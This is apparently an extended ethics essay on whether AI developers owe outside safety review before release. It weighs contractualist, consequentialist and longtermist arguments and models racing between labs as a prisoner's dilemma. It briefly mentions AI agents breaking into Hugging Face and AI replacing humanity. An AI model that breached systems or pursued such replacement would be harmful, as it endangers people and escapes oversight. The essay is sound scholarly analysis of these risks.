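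In *Informed Consent Out of Context*, Hansson (2006) examined attempts to extend informed consent to engineering, land-use planning and business, and concluded that they fail. A doctor deals with patients one at a time, but an engineer building a dam has to deal with everyone near it together. If each of them has a veto, nobody can build anything that affects many people. If they don't, Hansson thinks we shouldn't call the process informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

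Häggström accepts this and asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent" instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met. He would want this consent even if AI were certain not to kill anyone, because it is likely to upend work and the rest of society. In his reply to Bostrom, he said that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a blanket ban, which even he might find "a bit much", but that it was reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

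Approval by a majority of the world's people would be much better than asking nobody, but by Hansson's standard it isn't consent. No election exists in which the whole world could vote, so in practice the voters of a few countries would decide for everyone.

Aaronson raises a different difficulty. People ask who gave AI companies the right to release their models on an unsuspecting world, but they could ask the same about the entrepreneurs who released the printing press, electric power or cars. The printing press is a weak example, because no printer risked killing everybody. Cars are a better example, because they kill people who never agreed to the risk. Most of us still think it is permissible to drive to work, so something other than consent must explain why it is.

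### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Häggström's example fits contractualism well, though he doesn't name a moral theory. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles for regulating behaviour that no one could reasonably reject. We apply this test by comparing the reasons each person would have for objecting to a principle with the reasons others would have for objecting to the alternatives, so it doesn't require an actual vote or agreement.

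Scanlon counts only personal reasons, so I can object to a principle because of what it would do to me, but not because it would lower total happiness in the world. The reasons must also belong to single individuals, so a million people with small objections can't add them together to make a large one. *If contractualism, then AMF*, an article from Rethink Priorities, which researches how to do the most good, explains this with Scanlon's best-known example. Jones, a technician, is getting very painful electric shocks from equipment that is broadcasting the World Cup final. Rescuing him would interrupt the match for ten minutes. However many millions are watching, each viewer would lose only ten minutes of football, so we must rescue Jones.

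The taxi is an easy case. If a principle let drivers run a 1% risk of killing their passengers to save five minutes, a passenger with 40 years left would lose an average of 0.4 years, or nearly five months of life, and could reasonably reject it. Forbidding that risk would delay the driver by only five minutes, so the driver couldn't reasonably object.

This argument doesn't require the passengers to share a goal. One may want to see her daughter grow up, another may want to finish a novel, and a third may think, like Benatar, that humanity ought to die out but still not want to drown in a canal. Each has their own reason to object. The driver's wishes count too, but only as one set of burdens among others.

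This also avoids two problems with the everyday argument from survival. It explains why the duty falls on developers in particular, since theirs are the acts people could object to. It also supplies the missing "must", since the theory says an act is wrong *because* the agent can't justify it to the people it affects. Scanlon thinks we have strong reasons to want to be able to justify ourselves to others, which would explain why morality motivates us. A developer without that wish might not be motivated, much like Foot's uncaring man, but he would still be acting wrongly. He could also reject contractualism itself, and the existence of people with reasons to object wouldn't prove the theory to him.

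### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Scanlon's test is simple to apply when everyone knows who will suffer what, but with AI nobody knows this. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risky act by each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by how people fare in the possible outcomes (*ex post*).

Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, gives a case where the ex ante and ex post views reach opposite conclusions. Exactly one of a million people will die of a disease, but nobody can tell which one. A pill would protect them all but make them all feel sick, and each of them would rather run the one-in-a-million risk. Nobody wants the pill ex ante, but on the ex post view we should hand it out, because one person's death is weighed against a million people feeling sick.

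The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). As Rethink Priorities explains, one advantage of this view is that it can justify mass vaccination. Suppose a disease will leave everyone deaf in one ear, and a vaccine prevents this but kills one person in a million, or about ten people in a country of 10 million. Most people would probably take the vaccine, so ex ante nobody has a complaint. Ex post, each victim loses their life so that others can keep the hearing in one ear, and the programme looks impossible to justify.

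The ex ante view also has problems. Its verdict can depend on what we know. If a blood test showed that the vaccine would kill Elena, she would have a decisive complaint, although the same number of people would die either way. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging by outcomes instead. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the view can't explain why we owe compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices, who had no complaint when they were first exposed to the risk. Compensation helps make it fair to let people drive cars, but it can't help justify a risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it.

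To see what the choice means for AI, take two people who would each gain 20 years of life from a successful launch of superintelligence. This is far less than the 1,400 years in Bostrom's simplest model. Ana has 60 years left without it, and Ben has 8. If p is the risk that the launch kills everyone at once, Ana breaks even when

(1 − p) × 80 = 60, so p = 25%,

and Ben breaks even when

(1 − p) × 28 = 8, so p ≈ 71%.

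At a 50% risk of death, the launch cuts Ana's life expectancy from 60 years to 40 but raises Ben's from 8 to 14. Ex ante, only Ana can complain. Ben faces the same risk, and nobody asked him either, but the gamble is in his interest.

On an ex post view, we consider the two outcomes separately. If the launch fails, Ana loses 60 years and Ben loses 8. If it would have succeeded but nobody tries it, they each miss out on 20 years. Following Curran's method, we discount each loss by the chance that it won't happen. The table shows the strongest complaint on each side.

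| Risk of killing everyone | Ex ante, against launching | Ex ante, against never launching | Ex post, against launching | Ex post, against never launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ana, 20 years | Ben, 6 years | Ana, 30 years | Ana or Ben, 10 years |
| 30% | Ana, 4 years | Ben, 11.6 years | Ana, 18 years | Ana or Ben, 14 years |

At 50% both views forbid the launch. At 30% they disagree, because the ex ante view weighs Ana's possible gain against her possible loss, which leaves her with only a small complaint, while the ex post view considers her death separately from the possible gain. Since contractualists don't add up complaints, one Ben would outweigh eight billion Anas on the ex ante view, which would even let a developer risk killing everyone on Earth for the sake of a single old man.

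*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers a third option, which is to discount complaints by the objective risk rather than the risk as it appears to people with limited information. The difference could be large for AI. A coin that has landed under someone's hand is already heads or tails, though an onlooker would call the chance 50%. A finished model may likewise already be safe or deadly, and a developer's estimate of a 5% risk may only reflect the developer's ignorance. In that case, people have either a full complaint against being killed or none at all. This seems to me a good reason to find out whether a model is safe before releasing it, and outside review is one way to do that.

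### People who will never be born

The complaints discussed so far all belong to people who are alive now. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asks in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) whether contractualists can also count anyone else. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and involve psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can use only the last two, because people who never exist have no burdens to complain of and the loss of rational life and civilisation is not a personal reason.

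Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that she considers only the burdens we impose on people, when we can also fail people by not benefiting them. They borrow Derek Parfit's idea that existing could be good for a person without being *better* for that person than never existing. If we create someone, they will be glad to be alive, and their reasons in that outcome count against a principle that would have prevented their existence.

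Finneron-Burns had warned that if possible people could object to not being created, every principle would fail, because almost anything we do affects who is born. Beard and Kaczmarek say that possible people's claims needn't be as strong as those of existing people. That eases the problem, but it is odd to give possible people even a weak claim. A couple who stop at two children don't seem to owe a justification to a third child who never exists.

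The dispute matters little for a model that might kill everyone, since eight billion existing people would have strong complaints. It matters more for Torres's imagined AI system that persuades people to stop having children. On Finneron-Burns's view, reviewers could object to that system only because of its effects on people already alive, such as the despair Scheffler predicts among the last generation.

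### Endangering people and failing to protect them

Two arguments suggest that contractualism gives little support to people worried about catastrophes, though it may seem well suited to their concerns. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a philanthropist called Arthur who can pay for either a medical treatment or research on AI security, but not both. The treatment would save ten people who will otherwise certainly die. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country, saving 50 lives in expectation.

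Ex ante, Arthur should help the patients, because each of them faces near-certain death and each citizen faces only a minute risk. The ex post view also favours the patients, because an AI catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. The citizens have 100 million complaints of death, each discounted by 99.99995% and therefore far weaker than a patient's. If each citizen's risk were independent, about 50 more people would die without the research, and the ex post view would favour them.

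Some contractualists allow adding up complaints that are nearly as serious as the competing one. Curran doesn't think this helps. If Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road, he should cross to save her despite a very small risk that a car will kill him. She infers that tiny risks of death are not relevant when someone else is almost certain to die.

Rethink Priorities reaches a similar conclusion about charity. If contractualism is true, donors should generally prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets, to work on preventing extinction, which might reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000. But Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI would be the better choice if the risk to people now alive were high enough and a donor could reduce it enough.

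Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city of 10 million, and a government can either protect the city or cure one dying patient called Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but Curran's argument favours curing Donald, which she admits is hard to accept. She answers that a government can justify a whole programme of such projects, because over time it can expect some of them to save lives. She doubts that this justification works for efforts to shape the very distant future, which we can't reliably control. The risk of a catastrophe from a model released next year seems more like the volcano case than like those efforts.

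Both arguments are about whom to help. Arthur hasn't put anyone in danger, and if he ignores the AI risk, he fails to reduce it. A developer who releases a dangerous model creates the risk, as the taxi driver would by jumping. Rethink Priorities itself notes that causing harm seems harder to justify than failing to prevent it.

The competing complaints usually differ too. Arthur can reduce the AI risk only by letting ten people die. A developer who waits for reviewers typically loses some money and keeps customers waiting for a better product. If review lowers the risk from 5% to 2%, a person with 40 years left loses 1.2 years of life on average if the developer skips it, which is a much stronger complaint than any customer has about waiting for a better chatbot.

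The question is harder if the model could save lives. Suppose the model is the superintelligence that would give people 20 more years, the review takes a year, and Carl has six months to live. Immediate release gives him an expected 0.95 × 20.5 = 19.5 years. If the developer waits, he gets only his six months, so he loses about 19 years. Ana would gain only about 2.4 years from the review, so Carl's complaint against waiting is about eight times as strong as her complaint against immediate release. If we compare complaints one at a time and ignore everything else, Carl's outweighs Ana's, and the developer must skip the review.

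A contractualist can resist this by distinguishing a claim to help from a claim not to be endangered. Carl may not take a healthy stranger's kidney, even if he would gain far more than the stranger would lose. It seems he also may not have a developer put everyone else at risk to save him. The distinction can't be absolute, because an ambulance that runs a red light endangers pedestrians for the sake of a patient, and hardly anyone objects. But the danger to each pedestrian is tiny, much smaller than an extra 3% chance that everyone dies, and any of them may need an ambulance one day.

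Part of Curran's argument does carry over to developers. For a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths comes from adding up the risks to different people, which Scanlon doesn't allow. Each person can complain only about their own risk, which is roughly the risk of death a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country faces every 12 hours. A moderately useful product might justify that. If the chance were 2%, a person with 40 years left would lose nearly ten months of expected life, and their complaint would be serious. So contractualism supports Häggström if the risk is anywhere near as high as he believes, but is more permissive than he might like if the risk is very small. Even then, a developer can't defend each release in isolation, because Scanlon's test is about principles for everyone's conduct, and people can object to the total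 risk from all the releases a principle would allow.

Curran's argument also has implications for governments. A government that funds outside reviewers is helping people, and it might have to take the money from hospitals. Its duty to fund review could therefore be weaker than a developer's duty to submit to review, unless the government makes developers pay.

Under contractualism, every developer whose release would expose people to a serious risk would have a duty to submit it for review, whatever the developer wants, provided that nobody could reasonably reject a rule requiring this. The duty would not apply if the risk to each person, including the risk from other releases, was no greater than the risks we accept in ordinary life, or if a less burdensome safeguard worked as well. It also might not apply if waiting harmed someone so badly that they could reasonably reject the rule, though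 a dying patient's need for help probably isn't enough to justify endangering everyone else.

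## The argument from the size of the future

Contractualists compare complaints one person at a time, and they give people who will never be born a weak claim at most. A consequentialist can instead add up everyone's good, including that of all the people who would exist if humanity survived. The total is so large that preventing extinction seems to matter more than almost anything else.

### Parfit's two wars

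In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. With today's population of 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill only 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If the 1% who survived the first war could rebuild, most of human history could still be to come, and the second war would prevent all of it.

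He expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. People who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world would regret the loss of future achievements. Only the utilitarian argument provides a way to calculate the value of a given reduction in risk.

### A hundred million lives

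Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, did the calculation. On his most cautious estimate, a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years. If each lived for 100 years, that would make

10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives.

A millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸. Cutting the risk of extinction by that much, say from 5% to 4.999999%, is therefore worth

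10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million lives in expectation.

His larger estimate is 10⁵² lives, if most future minds run on computers. He says that even if that figure had only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives. Multiplying his numbers gives 10³⁰ lives, and it is a little disconcerting that an error by a factor of ten billion doesn't change his conclusion.

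In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years in settling our cluster of galaxies if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. He held this even though he estimated that every second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future's potential, while extinction loses all of it.

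At that rate, a review that cut the risk from 5% to 2% would be worth a delay of 30 million years. The earlier estimate for humanity was about 15 years, because it included the risk of other disasters during the delay. Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people now alive gave even shorter delays.

### If every century is dangerous

The figure of 100 million lives depends on counting future people and on expecting a long future. If future lives count for nothing, the same cut in risk saves, on average, only 80 of the 8 billion people now alive (8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸). Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if existing people won't live to enjoy the benefits of settling space, someone who counts only them should treat extinction as a very important problem, comparable to poverty or disease, but not as one that overrides everything else.

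David Thorstad's objection, in *High risk, low reward*, grants that future people count. He asks how many of them there will be if humanity also faces serious risks in later centuries. In his simplest model, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity's expected future is then worth

v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

If the risk is 20% a century, the expected future is four centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would raise it to five. If the risk is 0.1% a century, the expected future is 999 centuries, and removing this century's risk would raise it to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases, because humanity still faces the next century's risk.

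Reducing the risk by a fixed amount, such as 10⁻⁸, is worth that amount times v ÷ r, so it is worth less when the risk is higher. The table applies this formula to Bostrom's cautious figure of a billion lives per century.

| Assumption | Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|
| All 10¹⁶ future lives count, with no later risk | 100 million |
| All future lives count, with a 0.1% risk every century | 10,000 |
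| All future lives count, with a 20% risk every century | 50 |
| Only the 8 billion people now alive count | 80 |

People who worry most about extinction usually reply that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will fall to almost nothing if humanity gets through the next century or two. Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the argument. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only three. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do all she can to survive if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy herself.

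Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. He argues that growing wiser or richer probably won't reduce the risk nearly enough, and that colonies on Mars would be little protection from a hostile superintelligence. But in a footnote he sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, a large omission when the question is about AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that superintelligence is a risk humanity may have to survive only once, unlike nuclear war, which remains possible every year. A friendly superintelligence might also remove the other dangers. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, and admits that this is a subjective judgement.

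Even that may be more than the argument needs. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, points out that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. If there is a 1% chance that the first row of the table is right, the cut is worth at least a million lives, whatever the values in the other rows. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog. He thinks people should have to argue for giving a strong claim even a 1% probability. Chappell is right about the arithmetic, so calling the time of perils unproven isn't enough to refute the argument. Thorstad has to show that the time of perils is extremely unlikely, which his paper doesn't do.

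The dispute matters more to a charity that can change the risk only slightly than to the review requirement. If review cuts the risk from 5% to 2%, it saves 240 million existing people in expectation. On Thorstad's model with a 20% risk every century, the same reduction is worth 0.15 centuries of human life. Someone could ignore everything after 2150 and still value review highly, unless the delay deprived existing people of an even greater benefit.

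### What replaces the wish to survive

Unlike the everyday argument, this one has no premise about what anybody wants. If a long human future would be good, it would be good even if everyone alive had lost interest in it, and a developer who doesn't care about humanity has as much reason to protect it as one who does. The argument relies on three other premises.

1. Each additional good life makes the world better, and the value of these lives adds up.
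2. A life has the same value whenever it is lived and whoever lives it.
3. Everyone must do whatever has the best expected outcome.

The first is a theory of value, the second is an impartial standpoint and the third is a duty to promote value. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom adopts the first two as simplifying assumptions and says he won't try to settle the philosophical disputes about them. He doesn't assert the third, but says that reducing existential risk should dominate "whenever we act out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". A developer with no such concern can ignore this, as Dearnaley's alien could ignore the advice about survival. Bostrom also says that maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is at best a rule of thumb, because there are other moral ends.

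The third premise turns advice for altruists into a very demanding requirement for everyone. Many people already think consequentialism is too demanding when it requires them to give most of their savings to the poor. If the future is as valuable as Bostrom thinks, consequentialism could require them to neglect the poor and spend the money on preventing extinction. Thorstad notes that some readers will think doing this is wrong, not just more than duty requires.

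Even if all three premises are true, developers have a duty to accept review only as long as review is better than the alternatives. Suppose that review lowers the risk of extinction from a model by 0.3 percentage points, but the delay raises the risk from other causes by 0.2 points, perhaps because the model would have helped to stop a pandemic. Review is then the better choice, but if a new study shows that it lowers the risk by only 0.1 points, the developer must release the model without it. The size of the future doesn't affect which choice is better, because it multiplies both risks equally. It only makes mistakes more serious. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is worth ten trillion lives, so the developer's duty is overwhelming, even though one revised forecast can reverse it.

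A consequentialist could answer that developers are bad judges of their own models, so a fixed rule that they can't reopen for each release works best. That seems sensible and would make the requirement more stable. But the case for the rule would still depend on an estimate of how well it worked compared with other rules.

Longtermists, who think that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, often regard AI as the greatest existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that doubts about the arguments for that risk would make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive.

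Counting future lives also makes it hard to set an acceptable level of risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* starts from British radiation guidelines, which call for protecting people at any future time at least as well as people alive now. If this standard is applied to extinction and future lives are counted, the annual risk must be far below 10⁻²². The paper acknowledges that such a limit is controversial. No AI developer could show that a model met it. A consequentialist can avoid banning every release by comparing the risk of releasing a model with the risk of withholding it, but Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity doesn't allow that comparison.

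### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

If there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save ten billion lives in expectation. By this argument, the cut is better than saving a billion people for certain, even though there is a 99.9999% chance that it makes no difference and the billion people die. Critics call this kind of reasoning, which Pascal also used, fanatical.

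One reply is that the danger from AI isn't tiny. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that philosophers who dismiss it would be unreasonable either to be confident that the risk is negligible or to think we should ignore a risk that isn't. This is a good answer to someone who compares AI safety to Pascal's wager. But a 5% chance of catastrophe is compatible with a one-in-a-billion chance that a particular donation prevents it, and the objection is about the second number. The review requirement is less vulnerable to this objection than most donations if it cuts the risk by whole percentage points. If it cuts the risk by 10⁻⁸, a defender has to accept fanaticism or find another argument.

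### People who might never exist

Many people think we have reason to make people happy but not to create additional happy people. If they are right, the 10¹⁶ lives don't count in the argument, because nobody is worse off for never having existed. A Queen's University summary of a paper by the philosopher Owen Clifton describes this as a common objection to the utilitarian case for postponing extinction.

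The best-known reply is Parfit's, which uses the same point about future people's identities as Shiller's case for artificial successors. If a risky energy policy changes who is born, the people it harms in the distant future would not have existed without it. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy is worse for nobody, yet it seems wrong. Parfit concluded that we need a principle about the quality of people's lives, regardless of who those people are.

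That principle needn't favour creating more lives, however, because it could require only that whoever exists should live well. If we add that more good lives are always better, we reach what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. He thought an adequate theory would have to avoid this conclusion, but admitted he hadn't found one. So *Reasons and Persons*, which compares the two wars, doesn't supply the theory of value that the arithmetic depends on.

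A consequentialist could choose a theory on which the value of a population isn't the sum of the value of the lives in it. If the theory ranks outcomes by average happiness, for example, 10¹⁶ more people who are as happy as the average add no value. But according to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), recent defences of longtermism all appeal to the astronomical scale of the future, most plausibly to the number of people in it. Parfit's second group can still say that extinction would be terrible because of the lost art and science, but they can't say how many lives a small reduction in risk is worth.

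### Happier digital minds

If any good life counts equally, the lives needn't be human. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay on utilitarians at AI companies, argues that their theory could imply that AI should replace us. Total utilitarianism seeks the greatest sum of well-being, regardless of which species has it. If conscious AI systems got more pleasure out of each watt of electricity than people do, the theory would imply that they should get all the electricity. The essay warns that AI could become a real "utility monster", an imaginary creature from earlier critiques of utilitarianism that benefits so much from everything that it should have everything.

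Its main example is *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), which calls such minds "super-beneficiaries" and says that total well-being would be much greater in a world full of them. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* (Mathers and Arb, 2022), Shulman and Bostrom also think we should probably create such minds if adding happy people to the world is good.

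But Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise to replacing humanity. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%, and they favor something like the third option. For a total utilitarian, it is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. It could also be very good for humans, because the total would be so much larger than today's economy. If the total were the 10¹³ stars that Bostrom counted in our cluster of galaxies, humanity's share would be a billion stars. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring digital minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe and that respecting those interests naively could be disastrous for humanity, so they want people to plan which kinds of digital minds to create.

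The AI Frontiers essay calls the human share a "terrarium" and replies that it shows what utilitarians would choose if they couldn't have both. This is unfair to the paper, which argues for having both, but right about utilitarianism. The human share is a concession to other moral views, and a strict total utilitarian would rather not make it. The essay is less convincing about utilitarians' influence at AI companies. It relies heavily on friendships, marriages and links to the effective altruism movement as evidence, and it concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction.

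A total utilitarian does have a reason to keep humans alive for now, because the machines that replaced us might feel nothing. In 2013 Bostrom described such a future and counted it as an existential catastrophe. Nobody can yet tell whether an AI model is conscious, and waiting a year to find out would use up only a billionth of a billion-year future. But this reason would disappear if someone proved that the machines were happy. Reviewers who accepted total utilitarianism might then have to approve a model that would kill everyone, as long as its successors would be happy enough.

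### Whether humanity matters in itself

One could resist that result by holding that humanity has a value of its own, beyond the happiness of the people in it. Johann Frick thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art or a wonder of nature, and that responding properly to this value includes wanting humanity to survive. Scheffler's later work makes a related claim about the chain of human generations. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that earlier people made grave sacrifices for their descendants, and that we would wrong them by letting those sacrifices come to nothing. In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. For example, a soldier who died to protect his children may have achieved his aim even if he has no great-grandchildren.

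Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against all three "additional value" views. He defends the view that humanity's future is good only because of the welfare of the people in it. He begins with two futures:

- Everyone's life is just barely worth living. Nearly everyone would agree that this is better than extinction.
- Everyone's life is just barely *not* worth living. This seems worse than extinction, and he expects his opponents to agree, since they want humanity to flourish and not merely to continue.

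We can turn the first future into the second by changing one life at a time. If there are 1,000 lives, the welfare view implies that survival and extinction are equally good when 500 lives are good and 500 are bad, and that extinction is better when only 499 are good.

Someone who believes humanity has an additional value must still say at what point extinction becomes better than a mixed future. If that point is also 499, humanity's special value matters only when good and bad lives balance exactly, which makes it almost worthless. If it comes later, say at 430, nobody can explain why it isn't 431. Fanciullo's opponents could say that some mixed futures and extinction are too different to rank precisely, much as neither Bach nor Einstein was clearly the greater genius. But they would still have to say where extinction becomes definitely better, and Fanciullo thinks any answer would be arbitrary.

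He concedes that he hasn't shown these views to be false, because there may be a correct answer that we can't find. The difficulty is also less unusual than he suggests. People can't say exactly how many paintings they would let burn to save someone's leg, but that is a poor reason to think paintings are worthless. The welfare view needs similar judgements to decide how much pain makes a life not worth living. It also has trouble with a case in Queen's University's summary of Clifton's paper. A dystopia might contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet losing the utopia seems much worse.

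The choice between the two views determines what reviewers should protect under the review requirement. If humanity matters in itself, and "humanity" means human beings, reviewers have a reason to reject a model that would replace us with happier machines. They may have no such reason if only welfare matters.

If the value of good lives adds up, every good life counts equally no matter who lives it, and everyone must bring about the best expected outcome, then the argument from the size of the future would apply the review requirement to every developer, including those who don't care whether humanity survives. Developers would no longer have this duty if another option did more for the future, and they would have a duty to refuse review if a better estimate showed that review did more harm than good.

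## Companies in a race and the step from a common goal to each one's duty

A consequentialist developer has to guess what its rivals will do before it can tell what would be best. The leading AI companies reason in a similar way about safety. Their heads say they want AI to be safe, and some now say the whole industry is moving too fast, but they also say that a company that stopped alone would achieve little. If stopping alone would achieve little, every developer could share the goal of survival without any having a duty to stop.

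Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage once they were more capable. Anthropic would carry out only one of his three proposals alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The other two, common limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian ones, needed other companies or governments to act too. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), Sam Altman replied that he agreed and would also let evaluators in, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. At a staff meeting, Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI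 fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the companies may find it hard to agree.

Earlier in the year, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told Time magazine that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. In November, Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

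### How Anthropic's policy changed

Kaplan was defending a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that Anthropic introduced in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause, regardless of what rivals did, if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

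Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributes this to a collective action problem, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

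Anthropic still makes some commitments that depend on its competitors.

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and no rival is close to having one, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions for its own such models, and delay if it has to.
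- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers the case people worry about most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it keeps the decision for itself.

Anthropic also thinks that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. It thus accepts something very close to the review requirement as a rule for everyone, but declines to follow it alone. Instead, it plans to send its risk reports to outside reviewers, who can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release.

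### Two developers and a prize

An example shows how a developer could hold this position sincerely. Two developers each value human survival at 100 and being first with a new kind of model at another 30, which they split if they tie. Each can wait for outside review or race ahead without it. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if both wait, 10% if one races and 20% if both do.

A developer's expected payoff is the chance of survival multiplied by what it gets if humanity survives. If both wait, each expects 0.98 × (100 + 15) = 112.7. If only one races, it expects 0.9 × 130 = 117, and the other expects 0.9 × 100 = 90. If both race, each expects 0.8 × 115 = 92. The table shows these figures rounded, along with the results for a smaller prize.

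| Value of being first | Both wait | One races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 113 each | 117 for the racer, 90 for the other | 92 each |
| 10 | 103 each | 99 for the racer, 90 for the other | 84 each |

With a prize of 30, a developer whose rival waits gets 117 by racing and 113 by waiting. If the rival races, it gets 92 by racing and 90 by waiting. Each developer therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 92, when each would have got 113 if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers sincerely want to survive, and they value survival more than three times as much as winning.

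With a prize of 10, each developer does better by waiting, again whatever the other does. Only the prize differs between the two rows; the goal of survival and the value the developers put on it are the same. Waiting is always better if the prize is below about 19.5, and racing is always better if it is above 25. In between, each developer should do the opposite of its rival. So a developer can't work out what it should do from the common goal alone.

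The two companies together may still have a duty to wait. But when some members of a group won't cooperate, what each member ought to do can differ from what the group ought to do. Sterri and Skjelbred face the same difficulty in *Automation and Its Discontents* when they discuss how to win a ban on advanced AI. They treat everyone who works on AI safety as roughly a single agent that carries out its plan perfectly, and leave open the harder question of what individuals should do when only some people comply.

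The example doesn't show that racing is permissible, because its payoffs are only those of the developers. A developer that joins a race raises the risk to everyone from 10% to 20%. With 8 billion people, that is 800 million more expected deaths in return for a gain of 2 on the developer's own scale. Under contractualism, people could surely object to that even if a rival was already racing.

### What would make waiting worthwhile

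Promising to wait doesn't solve the problem if the developers care only about the payoffs. With a prize of 30, a developer gains more by racing if it is certain its rival will wait (4.3) than if it is certain its rival will race (2).

A penalty of more than 4.3 for racing would make waiting the better choice in every case, and so would a rule that the winner must share the prize equally. Under the sharing rule, racing alone would bring only 0.9 × 115 = 103.5, less than the 112.7 from waiting together, and a developer that waited while its rival raced would also get 103.5 instead of 90.

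But somebody has to impose the penalty, or the developers have to keep an agreement to share even when one of them could profit by breaking it. A penalty would also give the developers only a motive not to race. Racing would be a fault only if they had a duty that doesn't depend on what each stands to gain. Taking on the goal together might create such a duty.

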